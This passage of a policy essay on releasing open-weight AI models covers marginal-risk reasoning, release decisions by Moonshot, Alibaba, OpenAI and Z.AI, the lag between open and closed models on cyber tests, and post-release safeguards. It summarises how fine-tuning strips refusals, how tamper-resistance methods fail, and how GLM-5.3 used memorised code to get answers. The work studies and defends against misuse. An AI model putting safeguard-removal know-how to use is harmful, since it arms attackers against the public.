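where *q* is how useful the model is to that group. In Commey's baseline, sophisticated adversaries have a rate of 0.95 and the many scattered people who defend software a rate of 0.70. After one year, 39% of the adversaries and 50% of the defenders would still lack a substitute. Casual attackers have almost no other route, so for them release adds nearly the whole of *q*. These rates are illustrative assumptions, but they show how a release could add little for a spy agency and a great deal for a lone criminal.

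The excuse is most convincing when the adversary in question already has an adequate substitute. Withholding the model then takes a tool away from defenders without taking one from the adversary. In Commey's model, release is the better choice in that case if

Δ*b* + Δ*h* − Δ*m* > ρΔ*I*

The left side combines the yearly changes: the extra general benefits, plus the harm that better-equipped defenders prevent, minus the extra misuse by casual attackers. On the right, Δ*I* is the one-time loss from being unable to recall the weights, and the discount rate ρ converts it to a yearly amount. So even when a spy agency has a complete substitute for the model, the release does more harm than good if enough new criminals would use it.

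The substitute also has to be adequate for the same task. A public model that finds software flaws may be unable to carry out a whole intrusion. Price also matters. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) consider the added risk minimal when a release only replicates what is already cheap and accessible elsewhere. The availability of Kimi K3, which needs at least eight high-end AI chips, would not justify releasing an equally capable model that runs on one graphics card, because the smaller model would reach far more people. A closed model is only a partial substitute, since its supplier can monitor customers and cut them off.

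A release adds little risk if the same people can already get the same dangerous ability, at a similar cost, from weights that nobody can withdraw. Those conditions probably hold for many ordinary releases, but they are much harder to meet near the frontier, where there may be no public equivalent.

A large change in capability can go unnoticed when it happens through small improvements. If each of ten successive releases is 5% more capable than the best model already public, the last is 63% more capable than the starting point, even though no single release added more than 5%. Tse and colleagues warn that minor increases in risk can compound in this way and recommend that developers regularly review the cumulative trend. Comparing every new model with a fixed baseline, such as what people could do with the models public on a particular date, would show the accumulated change.

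### Can giving defenders a head start help?

Developers can also give a model to selected defenders first and publish it later. This works only if defenders put protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. Commey gives an example in which defenders take two years on average to deploy protection, while adversaries need three months to find a substitute. A one-year head start then succeeds about 11% of the time.

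Commey compares this head-start policy with controlled access, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with minimal restrictions. Each gives the best result under some assumptions. Across 2,048 combinations of inputs, open weights with safeguards are best in 44%, the head start in 31%, controlled access in 18% and minimally restricted weights in 7%.

These shares show how often each policy wins within the ranges Commey chose, and Commey says they can't be interpreted as probabilities. Controlled access wins in 8% of cases with narrow ranges and in 32% with wide ones. The comparison is more useful for identifying what needs to be measured, especially the amount of casual misuse and how quickly defenders can start using a new model.

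### Shared benefits and concentrated power

Supporters of open weights argue that counting only the harm from publication gives a distorted picture. Tse and colleagues, who wrote their framework for the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, cite privacy and outside scrutiny as benefits. They add that security teams can adapt a model to their own systems, and that people in poorer countries can build on it without paying for the training. Z.AI has a commercial interest because it publishes open-weight models, but several of these benefits do depend on having the weights.

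A more fundamental argument for release concerns power. Thorbecke, in *Why China can’t quit ‘open’ AI*, a Bloomberg Opinion column, describes open models as an antidote to the concentration of power that has come with trillions of dollars of AI investment. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) links such concentration to catastrophe, because a few actors who control powerful AI could become very dangerous themselves. If so, withholding weights also carries expected harm. In the invented example, publishing would be the right choice if it prevented more than $250 million of expected harm from concentrated power.

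Nobody knows how to reliably estimate that harm either. It could be enormous if a small group used closed models to dominate a country, but it's unclear how much open weights would do to prevent this. The group would still have the most chips and probably the best models. Few people can afford to run the largest open-weight models themselves, and publishing weights doesn't give anyone the means to train the next generation of models.

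Users of open weights can also depend heavily on a few suppliers. Thorbecke reports that Alibaba's Qwen family accounts for more than half of all downloads of open models. But Qwen users have some protection, because they can keep their existing copies if Alibaba stops publishing new models.

The replacement argument applies to benefits as well as harm. If nine equivalent models are already public, the tenth adds little danger, but it also does little to spread power or help researchers. A developer who says its release adds nothing for attackers because similar models exist can't consistently claim that it adds a lot for everyone else. There may be exceptions, such as a model that is much better in a neglected language.

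Many of the benefits can also wait a few months. Anderljung and colleagues consider open release an important public good, but compare dangerous capabilities to newly discovered software flaws, which researchers don't publicize until the affected companies have had time to fix them. A short delay does relatively little harm to a hospital or a university, though it may hurt a company competing for attention much more.

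### Why Moonshot opened its models

Actual release decisions fit some parts of this theory better than others. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) found that large laboratories had begun to restrict access because they wanted to protect their competitive position and worried about misuse. Outsiders often can't tell which motive mattered more, since both lead to the same decision.

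Moonshot's motives for publishing its models' weights are fairly clear. Graham Webster and Kevin Xu write in *Kimi's Tightrope* that the first Kimi model was closed and attracted so little interest that the company decided to publish the weights of later generations. Software developers then found the models good and cheap for programming. By July 2026, the release of K3 was on the front page of the *New York Times*.

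Publishing also helped Moonshot with a shortage of computing power. It had to stop accepting new customers for a time after K3's launch, so it needed other companies to run the model. Those companies could also serve businesses that would never send confidential data to a Chinese company's servers. But they kept revenue that might have gone to Moonshot, so Moonshot uses the K3 licence to ask large hosts to make a separate agreement.

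Webster and Xu give only business reasons for Moonshot's move to open weights. This suggests that danger didn't decide the matter, though it doesn't show that Moonshot ignored the risk of misuse. The externality argument fits well here, since the company benefited from publicity and partnerships while the harm from any attack would fall mostly on others. The unilateralist's curse is less relevant, because it concerns people who try to act for the common good and misjudge it.

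This account does not describe any government telling Moonshot to open its models. The US government has a role only afterwards, when it might restrict American companies that sign agreements with Moonshot.

### Why Alibaba closed its best model, twice

Alibaba has changed its mind more than once about releasing model weights. *The open-source runway* (Jordamøn, 2026) dates its first major closed release to Qwen3-Max in September 2025 and describes three more closed models within a few days in spring 2026. On 3 August, Alibaba launched Qwen3.8-Max and promised to publish the weights the following week (Zhang, 2026, *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models*). On 16 November, it launched Qwen4-Max without open weights. It promised to make smaller versions available soon, according to *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026).

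Open models had been very good for Alibaba because they brought paying customers to its cloud computing business. Jordamøn reports that by January 2026 people had downloaded its Qwen models more than a billion times from Hugging Face and built 113,000 variations on them. Alibaba's chief executive argued that developers who tried Qwen on their own machines would still need the cloud for finished products.

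But customers can run an open-weight model in someone else's cloud. Alibaba wants its cloud business to reach $100 billion in revenue within five years, so a top model that only Alibaba can sell serves that aim more directly. ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* gives the same explanation for the whole industry: Chinese developers have much less investment money than American ones and need paying customers. Developers could also charge for open weights. In August, TechNode's *Alibaba Reportedly Plans Revenue-Sharing Terms for Next Qwen Model* (2026) described a plan to take a share of revenue from large commercial users.

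*Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) reports Alibaba's claims that it removed training data likely to improve the model's skill at cyberattacks, kept data for defensive work, and added training to reduce chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. These precautions don't explain why Alibaba withheld the weights. Removing dangerous training data is one of the few protections that work even if a developer publishes the weights, so a company worried only about those risks would have had less reason to withhold them once it had removed the data.

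The Chinese government has praised open source in its policy documents, but ChinaTalk found that the government had not funded it. Alibaba closed its best model when that suited its business, despite the official approval of open source.

Keeping Qwen4-Max closed limits the spread of dangerous capabilities only to the extent that it can do things that public models such as K3 can't. Alibaba also went from closed to open and back again within a year, so the public can't count on it to keep the model closed.

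### Why OpenAI delayed gpt-oss

OpenAI is the clearest case of a developer that delayed a release because of possible misuse. Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, describe how it postponed its gpt-oss models in July 2025 to run more safety tests. After testing the models with harmful fine-tuning, OpenAI concluded that they were no more dangerous than existing open and closed models, and released them in August.

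OpenAI probably had a modest commercial reason to publish gpt-oss. Commey notes that some businesses want to keep data on their own premises or control when a model changes, which hosted access makes difficult. OpenAI could offer gpt-oss to those businesses while continuing to sell access to its strongest models. A delay of a few weeks took away little of this benefit.

OpenAI's conclusion was a form of the replacement argument. Petropoulos and colleagues call the comparison with other models sensible in some ways, but object that the baseline is a "moving target" because every release raises the level that the next developer can match. Including closed models in the comparison is also a problem because their developers can still withdraw them.

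The US government saw strategic value in advanced open-weight models, according to Petropoulos and colleagues, but OpenAI made its release decision without external oversight. Its tests were much better than none, but OpenAI chose them and judged the results itself, even though it wanted to publish.

Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar capability and presented no comparable tests. They may have tested in private and found nothing alarming. But if OpenAI had found its model too dangerous and withheld the weights, that decision would not have stopped the other two from publishing theirs.

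Some Chinese developers have since taken similar care. Tse and colleagues report that Z.AI cited the risk of misuse when it released GLM-5.3 in stages. It first let selected security partners test the model, then gave other users hosted access, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. This account comes partly from Z.AI's own staff, so it is not independent. Still, it shows that a company can test a model in restricted use and later publish the weights, as long as it can tolerate a competitor releasing first.

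## How far released models lag behind the strongest closed ones

Withholding a dangerous model protects people only until someone publishes an equivalent one. Most estimates from 2025 and 2026 put that delay at three to eight months for leading models. The figure depends on which abilities researchers test and how hard they try to elicit them from each model.

### How to measure a lag

Researchers first choose a set of tests and score every model on it. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, gives a simple formula for the lag at a given score. If an open-weight model comes out on date *D*, and the first closed model to score at least as well came out on date *T*, then

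lag = *D* − *T*

Z.AI's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, scored 51 on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. GPT-5.4 had reached that level 3.4 months earlier.

Researchers can measure the lag at a given score only once an open-weight model reaches that score. They can't yet measure it at 60, the score of Claude Fable 5, which was the best closed model in June. A lag of 3.4 months therefore doesn't mean that open-weight models will match the current best closed model in 3.4 months.

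The measured lag also depends on which dates are used, since a model such as Kimi K3 can be on sale before its weights are public. Closed developers have a model for some time before they announce it, so lags based on public dates probably understate how far open-weight models are behind the leading companies' newest models.

### General ability

In October 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models lagged the strongest closed models by three months on average, or about 7 points on its index of general capability. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) repeated the comparison for the period since January 2026 and found a gap of four months, or 8 points.

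A one-month change in the lag is small compared with the uncertainty about any single model. Epoch AI gives Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, a score of 151.6. K2.6 would be five months behind if compared with Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025, 153.5), but more than eight months behind if compared with GPT-5 (August 2025, 150.0).

The 8-point gap also looks larger than the gap in months, since closed models take about seven months to gain 8 points at their average rate of 14 points a year. One likely reason is that closed models improve in jumps, so an open-weight model can match a closed model's score from only a few months earlier and still be far behind one released last week.

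The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, borrows a method from the analysis of school exams. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. The probability that a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ is

*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−(θ − δ)))

Using 16 benchmarks in five fields, CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, was about as capable as GPT-5, released eight months earlier. CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty from the results of 35 models, then finds the closed model closest in ability to each open-weight one. V4 Pro scored 800 on CAISI's scale, and GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the comparison, scored 1,260. This means GPT-5.5 has about 14 times the odds of solving a given task. If V4 Pro solved a task half the time, GPT-5.5 would be expected to solve it 93% of the time.

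GLM-5.2 did better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) puts its overall ability level with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

### Cyber ability

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 paper from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares the hacking skills of GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro with those of earlier closed models on two kinds of test.

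One evaluation uses 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or attacking a website, which range from novice to expert level. Each model had five attempts at each task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. At all four difficulty levels, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which came out five months before V4 Pro.

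The other kind of test is a simulated network that the model has to attack from start to finish. In The Last Ones, the model gets initial access to a company network of about 20 machines and must complete 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert around 20 hours. AISI ran each model ten times with up to 100 million tokens per run. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a lag of just under seven months. V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the cyber frontier, so its lag on this test was more than seven months, outside AISI's headline range of four to seven.

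AISI considers the simulated networks weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It also can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks the hacking skill for the next step or has lost track of a long plan.

AISI had found lags of six to ten months in unpublished tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025. This suggests the cyber gap narrowed while Epoch's general gap widened slightly. But AISI's newer figure comes from only two models, so one unusually good release could account for much of the change.

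The open-weight models were also cheaper. At advertised prices, a full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. On narrow tasks that V4 Pro and Opus 4.5 both solved every time, V4 Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. AISI ran the open-weight models through other hosts, so its actual costs may have differed.

Other cyber estimates are similar. CAISI put GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6, as AISI did on its narrow tasks. A Lyptus Research study of 291 tasks, described by The Decoder, found an average lag of 5.7 months. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported that Z.AI's newer GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index, at a level the strongest closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

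### Why Kimi K3 was better at coding than at exploits

Kimi K3 came close to the frontier on popular coding benchmarks but did much worse when Britain's AISI and America's CAISI tested it together in July 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes results from ExploitBench, a test based on 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. A model gets credit for each stage it reaches, from triggering the flaw to running its own code on the target.

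The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, while the leading US models averaged 76%. The US models reached the final stage on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while K3 never reached it. On The Last Ones, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the leading US models.

The institutes could run only some of their usual tests on K3 because of how it was hosted. They also switched off the US models' filters, so the comparison shows what those models can do rather than what an ordinary customer can get from them.

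The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain K3's uneven results. If Moonshot copied Fable's answers, as US officials allege, it would have collected many programming answers but few sophisticated attacks, because Anthropic's filters block them. The test results fit this explanation, but they would also fit if Moonshot had concentrated on ordinary programming because its customers wanted it.

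Irregular, a company that tests AI models for cyber risks, instead thinks the remaining gap has less to do with knowledge than with reliability over a long operation. In its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, K3 showed strong technical skills and became the first open-weight model to complete one of the company's multi-stage attack scenarios, but it solved none of the hardest tasks, which involve finding flaws in real software.

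Small differences in reliability compound over many steps. Suppose a model has the same chance of completing each of the 32 steps in The Last Ones. With a 93% chance per step, it would finish about 10% of the time, and with 98.5%, about 62%. A coding benchmark made up of separate problems would hardly show the difference.

Z.AI soon narrowed the exploit gap, so not all open-weight developers shared K3's weakness for long. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Abdullahi, in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, attributes the improvement to further training rather than a new underlying model.

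### Why the estimates differ

| Source | What it tested | Open-weight model | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General index | Average of leading models | 3 |
| Edwards and Emberson | General index | Average of leading models | 4 |
| CAISI | Five fields, including cyber | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 |
| CAISI | Overall ability | GLM-5.2 | 6 |
| CAISI | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| AISI | Narrow cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
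| AISI | Narrow cyber tasks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5 |
| AISI | Simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 |
| Barry | Cyber index | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |

Much of the variation in these estimates comes from the choice of tests. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro about two months behind the frontier, while CAISI's put it about eight months behind. CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the scores and included some that developers couldn't have trained on. On one of these, an unpublished test called PortBench in which a model rewrites a program in another language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On a well-known public set of science questions, the scores were 90% and 96%. DeepSeek may have trained V4 Pro for the public tests, or it may have chosen to report tests that favored the model.

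Memorised answers can also inflate a score. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) describes tests in which Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs. GLM-5.3 used code it had memorised in training in about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Closed models do this too, so it isn't clear whether memorisation makes the lag look shorter or longer.

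Token limits have a large effect on measured capability. Lyptus Research measured how long the cyber tasks that models could complete would take a human. GPT-5.3-Codex completed tasks of 3.1 hours with two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million. Lyptus also found that this length doubled every 5.7 months, so raising the limit had about the same effect as ten months of progress, which is longer than any lag in the table.

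Attackers have a budget in dollars, so giving every model the same number of tokens is only one fair way to compare them. One Opus run on AISI's simulated network costs as much as about 70 runs with V4 Pro. Extra runs help a model that succeeds occasionally, but may not help one that gets stuck at the same step every time.

Results also depend on how much effort testers put into improving a model's performance. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's scores on maths tests fell by 5 to 10% without a prompt that Z.AI had supplied. AISI did not optimise its set-up for the open-weight models and says that it probably underestimated them slightly. Attackers could spend much longer tuning their set-up than a government institute that has a new model to test every few weeks.

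### What a few months are worth

If the length of task that models can do doubles every four months, an open-weight model that lags by *L* months can do tasks shorter by a factor of 2^(*L*/4). That factor is 2 for a four-month lag and about 3.4 for a seven-month lag, so when the best closed model can carry out a 20-hour attack, the best open-weight model could carry out one that takes six to ten hours. With Lyptus's slower doubling time of 5.7 months, the factor would be between 1.6 and 2.3 for the same lags.

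If closed models start to improve faster and the time lag stays the same, open-weight models will fall further behind in ability. But each ability will still reach the public just as soon after it first appears, so defenders will have no more time to prepare for it.

The lag can also be used to estimate when a particular ability will become public. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to finish The Last Ones. GPT-5.5 was the second, finishing it in two of ten runs, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Adding four to seven months to the April announcement puts an open-weight equivalent between August and November 2026. AISI warned that its measured lag could not predict whether open-weight models would repeat April's unusually large jump.

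K3 completed the attack in one of its ten runs, and Moonshot published the weights on 27 July, slightly earlier than predicted. But one success is weak evidence, because a model that finished only 3% of the time would have about a one in four chance of succeeding at least once in ten runs. By then, the best closed models were finishing six or seven times out of ten. The simulation also has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, whereas in a real network each failed attempt could alert the victim.

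GLM-5.3 came closer to Mythos Preview, at least at building exploits. Z.AI launched it in August and had published the weights by late September, when *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compared the two models. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 produced a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026). Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.AI and benefits if customers and governments worry about open weights. However, the Japanese results and a CAISI assessment also showed that GLM-5.3 had strong cyber capabilities.

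GLM-5.3 did less well at complete attacks. It finished 3 of Irregular's 13 multi-stage scenarios, while leading closed models finished 9 of 10 and 12 of 12 in separate tests, according to Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests*. Barry's estimate of a six-to-seven-month lag would also put it about level with the best closed models of early 2026, before Mythos Preview appeared. An open-weight equivalent did arrive on time for exploits, but the evidence that one arrived for reliable attacks on whole networks is much weaker.

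### Biology

None of these lags applies to biological weapons. AISI says its results support conclusions only about cyber. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biological questions and found that the model answered more of them than US models and fewer than other Chinese models. But CAISI scored whether the model answered and in how much detail, not whether the answers were correct. The results are therefore evidence about safeguards, and a model could do badly on the test by confidently giving useless advice.

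Science exams come closer to measuring ability, but the leading models' scores are now bunched near the top. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions, GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 both scored 91% and Mythos Preview scored 93%. These differences are too small to convert into a lag in months. FrontierScience shows a wider gap, with 75% for GLM-5.2 and 83% for Mythos Preview, but it mixes biology with physics and chemistry. Neither exam tests whether a model can help a novice work out why an experiment failed.

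To measure the lag in biology, researchers would need to score models' accuracy on a fixed set of realistic laboratory problems, test closed models with the safeguards switched off, and repeat the work for each new open-weight model. The lag could be longer than in cyber if developers remove dangerous material from their training data, or shorter if general scientific knowledge is enough.

### The adaptation buffer

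In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time defenders have to prepare between when a capability appears at the frontier and when it becomes widely available.

Toner argues that trying to keep a fixed capability out of everyone's hands indefinitely would fail. As the cost of reproducing it falls, a government would have to watch more and more people with smaller and smaller computers, and the controls would become more invasive and less effective. She would rather use the delay before it spreads to make society harder to attack. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar case for reducing the harm a capability does once it has spread.

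Toner says there are two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can wait before publishing open-weight equivalents, and researchers can get better at forecasting dangerous capabilities so that preparation starts sooner. She supports limited delays but objects to making them the whole strategy.

Anthropic used this lag to give selected defenders Mythos Preview first. Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) also noted a spike in vulnerability disclosures after Mythos. So a few months is long enough to find a lot of flaws, and companies that update their software automatically can fix many of them in that time.

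In a report listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, researchers gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for Firefox that were already public but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working exploits for six releases of the browser, for about $1,000 each. Software companies may therefore need to deliver fixes sooner after publishing them, and some could make this change within four months.

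Four months is also enough to warn the operators of power grids and hospitals, check that backups work and write plans for a major attack. It is probably not enough to replace old hospital equipment or industrial machinery that is hard to update, or to train staff at thousands of small organisations. If protection took organisations two years on average, as in Commey's example, and those still unprotected finished at a constant rate, only 15% would be protected after four months and 25% after seven.

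Defences against biological attack mostly take longer. Governments could begin stockpiling masks within four months and perhaps expand existing disease monitoring. Toner's other suggestions, including a universal flu vaccine and drugs that work against many viruses, would take years to develop. She thought models that could help novices create known pathogens were already close enough to forecast clearly, and that work on these defences should start before such models appear.

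Toner accepts that the buffer may be too short, and that a new technique for getting more capability out of already released models could end it even if no new model comes out.

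## Experiments on safeguards after the weights are public

After a developer publishes a model's weights, it can protect the public only through safeguards it built into the model before release. Trained refusals offer little protection, because people with the weights can remove them cheaply. Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data has worked much better in experiments, at least for biology.

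Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard of this kind. They think developers can only hope to make harmful fine-tuning sufficiently difficult.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI tried to build the most dangerous version of gpt-oss-120b that it could, and published the results on 5 August 2025 in *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*. Before gpt-oss, developers of open-weight models had mostly reported how often the released version refused harmful requests, which is a poor guide to what an attacker could turn the model into.

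Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker who had strong technical skills, relevant data and at least a million dollars to spend on computing, but who could not train a comparable model from scratch. They first fine-tuned gpt-oss until it refused almost nothing, and found that it did as well as before on general science questions. They then trained it to answer biology questions using a web browser, and to solve 264 capture-the-flag challenges, which are hacking puzzles where finding a hidden string of text proves success.

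The refusal rate of a released model can be misleading. On one set of long-form questions about biological threats, the released version scored zero because it refused to answer. The fine-tuned version beat the human experts' score of about 20%.

Wallace and colleagues compared the fine-tuned model with o3, a closed OpenAI model, and in biology also with open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

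| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical biology knowledge | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in lab protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long-form threat questions | Worse | No clear difference |
| Troubleshooting lab work | Worse | Clearly better |
| Four outside biology tests, on average | About equal | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 |
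| Professional-level hacking puzzles | Worse | Not compared |
| Simulated networks | Both failed without hints | Not compared |

OpenAI uses the label High for a model that could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, and it had judged o3 to be below that level. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities of open-weight models but did not advance them much. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

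Cyber training barely helped, raising scores on the professional puzzles by less than the margin of error. Most failures had little to do with hacking. The model misjudged time limits, mishandled its tools and abandoned promising approaches too early. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of them. An attacker searching open-source code for flaws on a private machine might be able to make that many attempts, but an attacker doing so on a live system would probably attract attention.

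### What the test could not settle

The result depends on the attacker OpenAI assumed. A government or a very rich group could spend more. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data were fairly small and included no previously unknown flaws in real software. They also used simple tools, and a system that splits a long attack between several copies of the model might do better.

OpenAI did not fine-tune the other open-weight models it compared with gpt-oss, so it probably underestimated their capabilities. Those models were already available and may have been closer to gpt-oss than their scores suggested, or even ahead, which seems to strengthen the case for releasing gpt-oss. But they may also have been more dangerous than their scores suggested.

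A model about as good as o3 may have been only slightly below the High threshold in biology. OpenAI had already treated a newer model, ChatGPT Agent, as High in that field as a precaution.

Petropoulos and colleagues pointed out that the comparison with other open-weight models also gets easier to pass with each release. Wallace and colleagues recognised the problem and wanted developers to consider a model's absolute risk as well as its marginal risk.

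### Training against tampering

Some researchers have tried to train models so that later fine-tuning can't easily restore a dangerous ability. One such method, TAR, trains a model against simulated tampering. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), which introduced TAR, reports that it was the first method to withstand the attacks in the paper's own tests.

TAR did worse when other researchers tested it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that two other groups found it struggled to resist fine-tuning. It also made the models' writing less fluent and damaged abilities it was supposed to leave alone. Methods of this kind had generally failed within several hundred steps of fine-tuning, each a small adjustment of the weights.

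The likely reason is that training a finished model to suppress an ability leaves most of the underlying knowledge in place, so a little more training can bring the ability back, even by accident. O'Brien and colleagues tested circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material. It quickly stopped working when they fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia text, much as a company might adapt a model to its own documents.

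Defences are hard to compare because each research group tends to choose its own attacks and measures of success. *TamperBench* (2026) describes this as a crisis of reproducible and realistic evaluation. It provides a common set of tests and applies nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models, including some with added defences. A shared benchmark should make it harder for a defence to look good only because its developers chose weak attacks.

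### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Removing knowledge from a finished model is difficult, so a developer can try to keep the model from learning it in the first place. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained some on all of the text and others on a version without documents that might teach the models about biological threats.

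The filter had two stages. A program first searched each document for words on a list of suspicious terms, such as "pathogen". Documents with at least two of these terms went to a small AI model, which classified their content as concerning or not. The filtering used less than 1% as much computing as the training. The strictest version skipped the second stage and removed every document the word search had flagged. These documents made up about 8% of the main training text, and many of them were harmless.

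To measure the effect, O'Brien and colleagues used multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons but not itself dangerous. They first removed many of the questions because a model could score 46% just by choosing the longest answer, compared with 25% by random guessing. On a harder version, in which the models could not compare the possible answers, the filtered models did no better than chance. The researchers saw no loss of ability on unrelated subjects.

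The filtered models also withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text on the missing material, over ten times as much as the best methods applied after training withstood.

That is still a small amount of training for a serious attacker. Each attempt took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, which would probably cost around a hundred dollars to rent. OpenAI's imagined attacker had at least ten thousand times as much to spend. O'Brien and colleagues accept that longer training would be cheap, but think good data may be harder to get. The relatively harmless data and questions behind their tests cost over $200,000 to create, and a dangerous collection would require rarer expertise. Most lone criminals could not produce one, though an attacker with a million dollars might.

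### When the information is in the prompt

Filtering removes knowledge from a model, but the model can still use that knowledge if it appears in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. An AI agent with a search tool could find such papers itself.

Circuit breaking made the models worse at using biological information even when it was in the prompt, so filtering and circuit breaking together resisted more kinds of attack than either did alone. But no defence in the study withstood fine-tuning combined with information in the prompt.

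O'Brien and colleagues argue that a model adds less to the danger when the information is easy to find, since people could look it up without AI. This argument is less reassuring for a strong model, which might combine scattered papers or explain why an experiment failed. The study could not test this because its models were too weak. The researchers had stopped developing the models once they could answer half of the original biology questions, and had not trained them to act as assistants or agents.

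### Why filtering gpt-oss seemed to do less

OpenAI also limited the biology in gpt-oss's training data by filtering out some hazardous material and roughly halving the text from several biology collections. To estimate the effect, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model with similar general ability that was trained on the full amount. After they removed refusals from both models, the two did about equally well on biology tests.

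A model trained on half of a large collection can probably learn most of what it would have learned from all of it, especially when papers repeat the same facts. O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, removed nearly everything their filter flagged. The two results are therefore compatible, though differences in the models and tests may also have contributed to the different outcomes.

Halving the biology text made disappointingly little difference, but Wallace and colleagues reasoned that an attacker might therefore also gain little by training gpt-oss on more of it. They did not test this, and they list further training on the missing documents as one way the model could become more dangerous than their worst case.

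O'Brien and colleagues also tried mixing in false information about biological threats. This did not lower the models' scores much further, and it often raised the scores of the filtered models. They suspect that even false documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

### Removable modules

Filtering removes knowledge that legitimate users need. A vaccine researcher, for example, needs much of the virology that a developer would want to keep from an attacker. A company could train one model with virology and another without it, but training a separate model for every combination of sensitive subjects would be extremely expensive.

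In July 2026, researchers from AE Studio, Anthropic and elsewhere described a cheaper method called GRAM. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, add small modules to the layers of a neural network, one for each sensitive subject. Text about virology always adjusts the virology module but adjusts the shared core of the network only some of the time. Ordinary text mainly trains the core. The output of each layer is

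*h*_out = *E*₁(*h*_in) + *m*₂*E*₂(*h*_in) + … + *m*_N*E*_N(*h*_in)

where *h*_in is the layer's input, *E*₁ is the core and the other *E*s are the modules. Each *m* is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. With four modules, one training run produces 16 possible combinations of subjects.

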